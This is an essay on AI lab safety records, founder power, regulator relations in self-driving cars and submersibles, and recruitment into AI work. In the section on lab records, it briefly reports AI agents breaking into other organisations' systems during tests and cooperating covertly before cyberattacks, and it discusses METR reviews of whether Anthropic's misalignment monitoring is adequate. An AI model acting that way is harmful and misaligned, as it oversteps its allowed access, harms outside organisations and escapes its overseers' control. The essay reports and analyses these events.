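The board's reasons for firing Altman are in dispute, though people often describe the firing as a failed attempt to stop a reckless founder. Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. At the 2026 trial, Toner and McCauley testified about the decision, and Altman called the events an "incredible betrayal".

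The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. If nearly all the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with almost nobody in it. Altman's control as a founder came from his personal standing, so no change to the voting shares would remove it.

Admiration probably explained only part of that standing. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many would have lost a fortune if the company had collapsed. They also had little reason to trust directors who would not explain themselves. A little-known chief executive with the same financial support might have survived too, but Microsoft probably would not have offered to rebuild a laboratory around such a person within three days.

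Musk's co-founders, who refused him control in 2017 before he had it, had more success than the directors who tried to remove Altman after employees, investors and customers had come to rely on him. A board that may one day need to overrule a founder would do better to prepare early, for example by agreeing who would run the company without the founder and giving employees evidence they could judge.

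### How the labs compare

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

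| Company | Founded | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 2004 | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 2023 | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
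| DeepSeek | 2023 | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 2023 | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

No company did well on "existential safety", which means preparation for extreme risks from future AI, such as losing control of it. Marks were similarly poor in the previous edition, which appeared in December 2025. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) at the time that reviewers found it "jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

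Small differences in the scores mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C but missed the higher grade by only 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Larger gaps, such as the two points between Anthropic and xAI, are more informative.

The index measures what companies disclose as well as what they do. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or easily tell secrecy from bad practice. Some indicators also reward cooperation or agreement with the institute, such as answering its survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode AI, and the index also judges companies on how they responded to laws such as SB 53. A company that opposed that law for honest reasons could lose marks.

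Favouritism towards Musk is unlikely to explain the results, because his company failed even though he had given the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015.

### xAI's record

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the July index, and for the first time did not answer the survey. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company has a safety framework, but nobody at xAI has clear authority to act when a model crosses one of its danger thresholds, so the reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research.

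The worst public failure involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. In December 2025 and January 2026, people on Musk's social network X used it to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited image-making to paying subscribers and later announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

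This case links a founder's attitude to harm more directly than most. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for suggestive pictures since August 2025. This kind of abuse was foreseeable, and the company restricted the tool only after a public outcry. Still, no public record shows whether an employee warned against the release or, if so, who overruled the warning.

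Other labs have faced accusations of serious harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. Families have brought similar cases against Google. A jury decided against Meta in a $375 million case about children's safety. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its AI and lost a contract. But the index's reviewers criticised the company over a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 children. Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system.

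*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Most of that news came too late to affect the July grades, as did OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October.

Counting scandals would be a poor way to rank these companies. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, so more tragedies would involve it even if both were equally safe, and nobody publishes comparable rates of harm. Companies that investigate themselves also find more incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in that the company discovered only when it gathered more transcripts to share with METR.

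### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic has the highest grade and has also let outsiders examine its reasoning closely. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

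Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that estimate for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

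The best-rated lab could not convince a sympathetic evaluator that its protections would be enough. This matters for the whole comparison because a lab can have a good safety record while its models are weak and lose that record when the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

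METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had more access for a companion study published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

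The reviews sometimes lead to changes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. Without a comparable review of xAI, outsiders can't tell whether its internal practices are better or worse than its public record suggests.

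### What might explain the differences

Founders' distrust of other labs explains little of the variation in the grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose founders distrusted existing labs, average about 1.9 points, compared with about 1.7 for Google DeepMind and Meta, the other two labs with American owners. The grades of the first three labs also differ from one another far more than these two averages do.

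Money doesn't explain the ranking either. Alibaba and Meta are much richer than Anthropic was when it published its first safety framework, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Good safety work takes money, but plenty of companies that have the money don't do it.

Company age fits the lowest grades better. All three companies with failing grades were founded in 2023, and a young company trying to catch up may put off hiring safety staff and writing policies. But Anthropic is younger than every company graded below it except those three, and it published its framework at two years old.

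Founder control may be linked to lower grades. The two highest grades went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which no founder controls through votes. Musk controls SpaceX, Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Google's parent company. Anthropic also created a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can elect directors. But five companies are too few to establish a rule, and the OpenAI crisis showed how much power a founder can have without votes.

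Even at the better-rated companies, it is often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment that executives wanted. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases.

The changes in rank since December are also hard to attribute to founders. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge throughout. Meta published a fuller safety framework and changed some of its leaders, while xAI stopped answering the survey. A founder's character can't have changed that much in seven months, so decisions about staff, policies and disclosure must account for much of those changes.

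Hiring may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI differ from xAI. From the start, both recruited researchers who cared about safety, and both have produced more substantial safety research than most of their competitors, according to the index. Such researchers can write a framework, run the tests and complain when managers ignore the results. A founder who distrusts other labs can hire them, but their influence depends on whether the founder listens.

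## What happened when makers of cars and submersibles resisted safety authorities

AI labs publish very little about how often their models harm people, but companies that make driving software in the United States have to report serious crashes. These companies have treated regulators in very different ways. George Hotz cancelled a product rather than answer a regulator's questions. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona after California objected that they had no permit. Several companies that resisted regulators went on to have deadly accidents. But Cruise, which left the worst part of an accident out of its reports, belonged to General Motors, one of the world's most established carmakers.

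### How regulators count crashes

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that chatbots and driving software both make statistical guesses based on training data, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had guessed where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct readings from its laser sensor. Some of the essay's claims about chatbots are outdated, but its driving examples are still useful.

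The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021. Many of them concern driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a crash after learning of it. This deadline applies if the system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

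These crash reports can reveal a pattern of failures, but they can't be used to rank companies. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) counted 392 driver-assistance crashes, and the companies knew how badly people were hurt in only 98 of them. Tesla accounted for nearly 70% of the crashes, partly because its cars report them automatically, according to Michigan Public (2022). Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. NHTSA declined to add that requirement in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying it designed the system as an early warning, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

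### The letter to comma.ai

In September 2016 Hotz presented the Comma One, a $999 kit with a $24 monthly subscription. Robohub's *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance* (2016) describes how the kit replaced the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and Acuras, added a camera, and took control of the steering, accelerator and brakes. The kit's slogan was "Ghostriding for the masses", although Hotz wrote that it would not make a car autonomous.

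On 27 October NHTSA's top lawyer sent George Hotz 15 questions, which Tatarevic (2016) reprinted in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. The agency asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what traffic the device was safe, what tests supported those answers, and what would happen if someone installed it in an unsupported car. It urged Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure the product was safe, but did not forbid them. He had two weeks to answer under oath or risk a fine of up to $21,000 a day. Fortune (2016) reported that the agency also warned it could ban sales if it found the device defective.

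Hotz cancelled the Comma One the next day. He complained on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats, and said he would rather build "amazing tech" than deal with "regulators and lawyers". An NHTSA spokesman replied that the cancellation was Hotz's own decision, according to IndustryWeek's *NHTSA Scared This Self-Driving Entrepreneur Off the Road* (2016). Tatarevic thought Hotz could have answered the questions in a day. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argued that NHTSA wanted evidence of safety, as it did from the rest of the industry, and was not trying to close the company.

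Hotz had some reason to feel threatened, because a fine of $21,000 a day would have used up his company's $3.1 million in funding in about five months. But the fine applied only if he failed to reply, and a company planning to start selling within weeks should already have known where its product was safe.

In November Hotz gave away the software, called openpilot, and plans for a phone-based device to run it. He later said in an interview for Reason's *Super Hacker George Hotz* that he had expected to sell perhaps 1,000 kits for a total profit of about $400,000, less than a lawsuit would cost. He called publishing the plans a "more clever way to avoid a lawsuit" with basically the same outcome. Hotz may have disliked regulators, but cancelling the kit also made commercial sense.

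Few people used openpilot at first: Zaleski (2017), in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*, reported 73 drivers. Open code also lets strangers find and repair faults. But NHTSA lost its chance to examine test results before the launch, and Hotz could not recall the code once it was published, just as an AI developer cannot recall published model weights.

Fame probably made Hotz easier to regulate. A Bloomberg article in IndustryWeek speculated that other programmers were running similar systems with less publicity and that NHTSA would not find them all.

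### Openpilot's record

Comma.ai later resumed selling devices. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) counted driving software as vehicle equipment and named Hotz, as the company's chief executive, among those required to report crashes. He stepped back from daily management in 2022. The company now has devices in more than 30,000 cars, which it says have driven over 414 million miles.

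In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot over five crashes that killed three people and injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The cars appear to have failed to respond to vehicles that were stopped, moving slowly or merging into their lane. The Chinese motoring publication 汽车商业评论 points out in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) that the investigation is not a finding of fault, and that a device can be switched on without controlling the car.

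Some of the cars may have been running versions of openpilot that third parties had modified. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), relays a TechCrunch report on one of the fatal crashes, which apparently happened in Louisiana in February. A Toyota running one such version, FrogPilot, hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat.

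In *We Are Alarmed to Learn That People Are Installing DIY Self-Driving "Mods"*, Landymore (2026) blames open-source software for making it easy for anyone to run custom driving systems. Comma.ai can't test every change that strangers make. NHTSA's reporting rules apply only to the companies named in them, so the owner of a modified car doesn't have to report a crash.

Hotz did think about safety. He told Reason that a driver could always take over by touching a pedal, and that openpilot limited how sharply it could turn the wheel so the driver had time to react. But the company also limits how hard the software can brake, and warns that openpilot may perform poorly when a vehicle is stopped in its lane. Limiting the braking prevents some accidents but makes others more likely. Tesla and Ford have faced similar investigations, according to IT之家, and Ford isn't a maverick, so trouble with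 stopped vehicles is poor evidence about Hotz's attitude.

Nobody can yet say whether openpilot is safer than an ordinary driver. Three deaths in 414 million miles would be about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a US average of roughly 1.2. But an older company figure suggests openpilot was driving for only 56% of the miles. Counting only those miles raises the rate to about 1.3, and one more crash like the Louisiana one would raise it to 2.2.

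Drivers probably also use openpilot mostly on motorways, where deaths per mile are lower. The list of crashes may be incomplete too. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company may not learn of a crash in a private car unless the owner tells it.

In 2016 NHTSA had asked Hotz what traffic the device was safe in and how he had tested it. A careful answer might have drawn attention to stopped vehicles ten years earlier, or it might only have led to a warning like the one the company now gives.

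### Uber's test cars

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona, whose governor had promised less regulation. Uber was still run by Travis Kalanick, the co-founder who had built the company by fighting taxi regulators.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its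 own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB put the immediate blame on the safety driver, who had been watching a television show on her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers badly and doing too little about the boredom that comes from watching a machine drive. The NTSB traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety manager for the test programme, and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not supervising the tests closely enough.

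*The Information* later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the test programme, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that the cars were having accidents too often and that the company wasn't learning from them.

The case fits the worry that a company used to defying regulators will also ignore its own staff. But Kalanick had stepped down as chief executive nine months before Herzberg died, so removing a defiant founder was not enough to make the programme safe. Uber restored the second person and made many other changes only after the fatal crash.

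### Tesla in investigations and in court

Tesla sells driver assistance called Autopilot and a more capable version called Full Self-Driving, both of which require an attentive driver. Its disputes with NHTSA have often been about information. In its 2021 *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc*, NHTSA asked about agreements that discouraged customers who tested new software from criticising it, and expressed concern that the company's practices could impede access to safety information. A later special order concerned changes that might let some drivers use Autopilot for long periods without a reminder to hold the wheel.

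In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger warnings. NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation the following April, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen. It concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much the system let them do. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. By late 2025 NHTSA was also investigating reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights, and why Tesla had reported some crashes months late.

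Juries have disagreed about whether Tesla is liable for crashes involving Autopilot. Tesla won the first trial over a death blamed on the system, Fortune (2023) reported. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) describes a second case, over a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee dropped his phone, looked down and drove through a junction at high speed with Autopilot on. His car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

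The Florida trial also supports the case for independent hackers. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash. According to the *Washington Post*, a hacker hired by the victims' lawyers recovered the data from the car's computer. He needed technical skill and a willingness to doubt Tesla, but the discovery mattered because a court could act on it.

Much of this fits the view that Musk's hostility to regulators makes Tesla less safe. But Tesla's crash total partly reflects how many cars it sells with these features. Although NHTSA can show that Tesla did too little to supervise drivers, it can't determine how many of the people who died would have lived if Musk had respected regulators more.

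### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project and carries passengers in driverless cars, publishes the most useful safety figures of these companies. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human crashes from police records. They adjusted the human rates for the kinds of roads Waymo uses and for minor injuries that people don't report to the police.

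Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees did the analysis, but other researchers can check much of it because the crash reports are public. The analysis can't establish how often the cars kill people. At the national average, human drivers would cause fewer than one death over the distance the cars drove, so even a record with no deaths would prove little.

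Waymo has had trouble with regulators too. It sued California in 2022 to keep some safety details secret, and in December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo is still good evidence that a company can develop driverless cars while reporting to regulators. That doesn't prove cooperation made the cars safer, since Waymo also had a long head start, expensive sensors and a very rich owner.

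Cruise, like comma.ai, began by developing a kit for existing cars, but it abandoned that plan and sold itself to General Motors in 2016. Robohub noted that Hotz accused Cruise of selling out. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met California officials the next day. Over 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, but nobody at the meeting mentioned it. The staff had planned to show a video instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. The firm found no deliberate plan to deceive, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its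 early reports to NHTSA, which fined the company $1.5 million. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and paid a further $500,000 to settle a criminal case. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

Cruise's owner, General Motors, was more than a century old and had its own lawyers and safety staff, but it did not prevent any of this. The case is therefore a strong argument against blaming mavericks alone. It doesn't clear founders, because co-founder Kyle Vogt was running Cruise at the time and resigned the following month.

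### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, the maker of the Titan submersible, rejected outside safety checks more openly than any of these car companies, although the Titan had no AI driving it. OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive, Stockton Rush, built the craft with a carbon-fibre hull to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. He told *Smithsonian* magazine in 2019 that the industry was "obscenely safe" and that its regulations held back innovation. OceanGate chose not to have an independent body certify the Titan, arguing that explaining every innovation to outsiders would slow it down. The hull imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

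The US Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that the main causes of the Titan submersible's implosion were OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. The company had kept using the hull after a loud bang on a 2022 dive, even though its sensors had recorded a change in how the hull behaved under pressure.

The Coast Guard also described a toxic workplace in which OceanGate fired senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to keep others from raising safety concerns. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, wrote a report on the Titan's faults in January 2018 and lost his job. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, but OceanGate sued him and he eventually dropped the complaint. The Coast Guard found that the agency had been too slow to investigate and called this a missed opportunity to intervene. Supporters of protected dissent want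 employees to report faults as Lochridge did, but in his case the protection failed.

The investigation also offers some of the most direct evidence that admiration can do harm. It concluded that OceanGate had used intimidation, special allowances for scientific work and its "favorable reputation" to avoid scrutiny. That reputation came partly from defiance and partly from the company presenting itself as a partner of scientists and explorers. But people who admired the company had less reason to ask why no independent reviewer had approved the submersible's hull.

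Rush piloted the last dive himself, so he presumably believed the Titan was safe enough, and sharing the danger did not correct his judgement. The film director James Cameron had also dived in an uncertified experimental submersible, but he went alone and said he would never carry passengers in one. He could therefore experiment without asking other people to risk their lives on his judgement.

### What the comparison leaves out

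Seven people died in Uber's test programme, aboard the Titan and in the Florida Tesla crash, and investigators learned a great deal from each accident. But these companies are famous partly because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often defiant founders avoid accidents. A fair test would be to take every company that made similar products, record how each treated regulators before any accident, and compare injuries per mile or per dive. Nobody has done this, and it wouldn't work for deep-sea passenger submersibles because too few companies make them.

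The products also differ too much for a simple ranking. A driver can correct openpilot or Autopilot, but may also stop paying attention because the system usually works. Waymo's passengers do not supervise the driving, so they can neither correct it nor fail to monitor it. The Titan's passengers had no way to escape once the hull failed.

AI models are even harder to judge, partly because nobody can list all their uses. Car crashes leave wreckage, a location and usually a police report, but if a chatbot gives bad medical advice or helps someone write malicious code, the developer may never hear of the harm. AI models also have no obvious equivalent of miles driven for calculating a rate of harm.

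NHTSA could wait for five crashes before opening its openpilot investigation because each crash did limited damage. To prevent an irreversible AI disaster, a regulator would have to ask for evidence of safety before release, as NHTSA did in its letter to Hotz, and be able to act if the developer refused to answer.

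## Who is drawn into AI work and who stays away

Admired people can change how many others enter AI work, which people enter, and what newcomers think good work looks like. These effects can conflict. For example, a hero who doubles the number of applicants may also discourage people who feel they have nothing in common with that hero. Evidence about who avoids fields that prize genius is fairly good, but evidence about how many people any one hero has recruited is much weaker.

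### Routes that ran through individuals

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking and AI, which became the founding texts of LessWrong. He then spent five years publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. When Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers in 2012, about a fifth said the story had led them to the forum. Supporters also used it to recruit. In 2019 the managers of a charitable fund recommended spending $28,000 on copies for winners of mathematical olympiads.

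Yudkowsky's essays attracted people who build AI as well as people who warn about it. A computer scientist at Georgetown University lists some of the connections in Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper. Greg Brockman of OpenAI reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the board fired Altman, has a character named after him in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, though by then Yudkowsky wanted the opposite.

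These connections show that people read him, but not that they would have stayed out of AI otherwise. Hassabis, for example, had a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked on AI for video games before he founded DeepMind. The essay credits Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley's AI community, gave more credit to the less famous Luke Nosek of Founders Fund in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Drawing on a biography of Hassabis, she said that Nosek made the investment because he believed in AGI, while Thiel and other investors thought it crazy to fund a company with no business plan. Both accounts could be true, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Nosek the decision to invest.

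Since 2011, the Thiel Fellowship has paid some 20 to 30 young people a year to skip or leave university. Chris Olah, a fellow, later co-founded Anthropic and helped establish the study of what happens inside neural networks. Buterin and the founders of Mercor, which hires experts to help train AI models, were also fellows. But a few hundred fellows in 15 years, many of them in other fields, can't have added much to the AI workforce directly. The fellowship also picks people who already stand out, so their success doesn't show what the money achieved. It may have had more influence on people who never applied, by persuading them that a degree is optional.

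Podcasts reach a large audience. Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman interview the heads of AI labs for hours at a time, and 80,000 Hours uses its podcast to encourage listeners to work on AI risk. Y Combinator, which Sam Altman ran from 2014 to 2019, funds hundreds of start-ups a year. Download figures and lists of start-ups don't show how many people changed careers because they admired someone they heard or met.

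There are few good figures on how people in AI safety first heard of the subject. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people it thought likely to do valuable work on humanity's long-term future, many of them on AI. They credited friends, student groups, 80,000 Hours, and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among other influences. The funder chose whom to ask, and because the survey predates ChatGPT, newer recruits may have come by other routes.

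Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Over those three years, ChatGPT appeared, Hinton and Bengio spoke out about AI risk, donors gave more, and training programmes such as MATS placed hundreds of newcomers with experienced researchers. Yudkowsky's readers probably made up a larger share of the first 100 people than of the latest 700.

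### Fields that prize brilliance

The best-known evidence on who enters a field comes from universities. In *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015), Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues surveyed 1,820 academics, from graduate students to professors, in 30 fields at American research universities. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as the claim that top scholars in their field need a special aptitude that can't be taught. The researchers compared each field's average rating with the share of its American doctorates earned by women. Women were earning less than 20% of doctorates in physics and computer science, but more than 70% in psychology and art history.

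Fields whose members put more weight on innate brilliance had fewer women. The correlation was −0.60, so differences in this belief could statistically account for about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in women's share between fields. The pattern was similar for African Americans but not for Asian Americans, which fits the researchers' explanation that people avoid fields requiring brilliance if they are stereotyped as lacking it. Long working hours and the selectivity of graduate programmes explained the gap between men and women less well.

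The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn disputed the result later that year, finding that a field's belief in brilliance no longer predicted its share of women once they accounted for its applicants' mathematics and verbal test scores. Cimpian and Leslie replied that the measures in that analysis overlapped too much to separate their effects, and that better-designed versions still supported the original finding. With only 30 fields to compare, it is hard to rule out every other explanation.

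Experiments avoid that difficulty. In 2018 Lin Bian, Leslie, Cimpian and a colleague showed people descriptions of jobs and internships that called for either brilliance or dedication. Calling for brilliance lowered women's interest relative to men's. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found that American girls start avoiding games meant for "really, really smart" children at about age six, but a Japanese team only partly reproduced this result. The effect on adults is more relevant to AI, though showing interest in a hypothetical internship is a much smaller decision than choosing a career.

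These studies suggest that the image of the lone genius puts some able people off. The hacker ethic held that people should be judged by their work, regardless of race, age or degrees, but a newcomer who thinks the work requires a rare gift may never submit any. About nine in ten respondents to the 2012 LessWrong survey were men. The lone-genius image could help explain this, but so could several other factors, including the forum's heavy recruitment from programming and mathematics, where men were already a large majority.

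The brilliance studies don't show what happens inside AI labs, because Leslie and her colleagues compared academic fields, not employers. They also measured belief in innate talent, which someone can hold while respecting every regulator and professional association. A shortage of women doesn't prove that a lab's products are dangerous, but it could contribute to the danger if people with different experience look for different faults. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two Black women, found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Employers and reviewers of any background could have checked for this earlier, but apparently hadn't.

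### What newcomers learn to admire

Sun thinks Silicon Valley increasingly rewards "vice signaling", where start-ups win attention by announcing something antisocial. Her examples are Mechanize, which wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". Columbia University had disciplined one of Cluely's founders, Roy Lee, in a dispute over an earlier tool for cheating in job interviews. Lee publicised the dispute, and Andreessen Horowitz later led a $15 million investment in the company. Cluely is an unusually clear case of celebrating mavericks because Lee's defiance was a selling point.

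In the same circles, Sun says, "doomer" has become a low-status label for anyone who wants to slow AI down. She worries that the label discourages impressionable young people from doing safety work. But she limits the claim to start-ups and their investors. At the labs, technical safety research is well respected, partly because scientists as eminent as Hinton have urged people to do it. She is more concerned about journalists and policy researchers, who earn far less than lab employees and whose colleagues may mock them for taking extinction seriously.

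The AI safety community has its own ideas about what deserves respect. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied them in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), looking at the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from a charity, win a prize from a donor and then publish on the same forum, meeting many of the same people at each stage.

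Close networks help a small field because researchers can find collaborators quickly, and a funder can back an unknown 22-year-old whom a trusted colleague recommends. But people can also rely on reputation instead of checking. On LessWrong, users whose posts have earned more approval have stronger votes, so people the community already respects have extra influence over what others read. Someone who doubts a shared assumption may also have to persuade the people who decide on grants and jobs.

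Ahmed and her colleagues describe how the community works but don't measure how uniform its opinions are. Its members argue in public about how likely a catastrophe is and whether to work at labs at all. They are more likely to agree on what they take for granted, such as the idea that AI much more capable than people is coming fairly soon.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes rules that would make reputation matter less. Safety researchers must show that a system won't do something terrible, which is harder than showing that it can do something useful. A model that behaves well on 99.9% of tests may still fail disastrously on the rest. Navaie therefore wants safety claims to meet eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. A scale of disclosure levels would let researchers withhold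 dangerous or commercially sensitive details without keeping everything secret.

In a pilot, Navaie checked ten AI safety papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Navaie coded all ten papers alone. The pilot also included no ordinary AI papers for comparison, so it can't show that safety research is worse than the rest of the field. It does suggest that readers often have little to judge a paper by except the paper itself and its authors' reputations.

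### Money and the fear of being left behind

Labs pay extraordinary salaries, which is a simpler explanation for who works in AI. Sun spoke off the record with researchers at the leading labs, many of whom expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. Some joked about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of an AI company. She thinks few believe in it literally, but she has had many conversations with young workers who chose a lab job because they feared ending up in that underclass.

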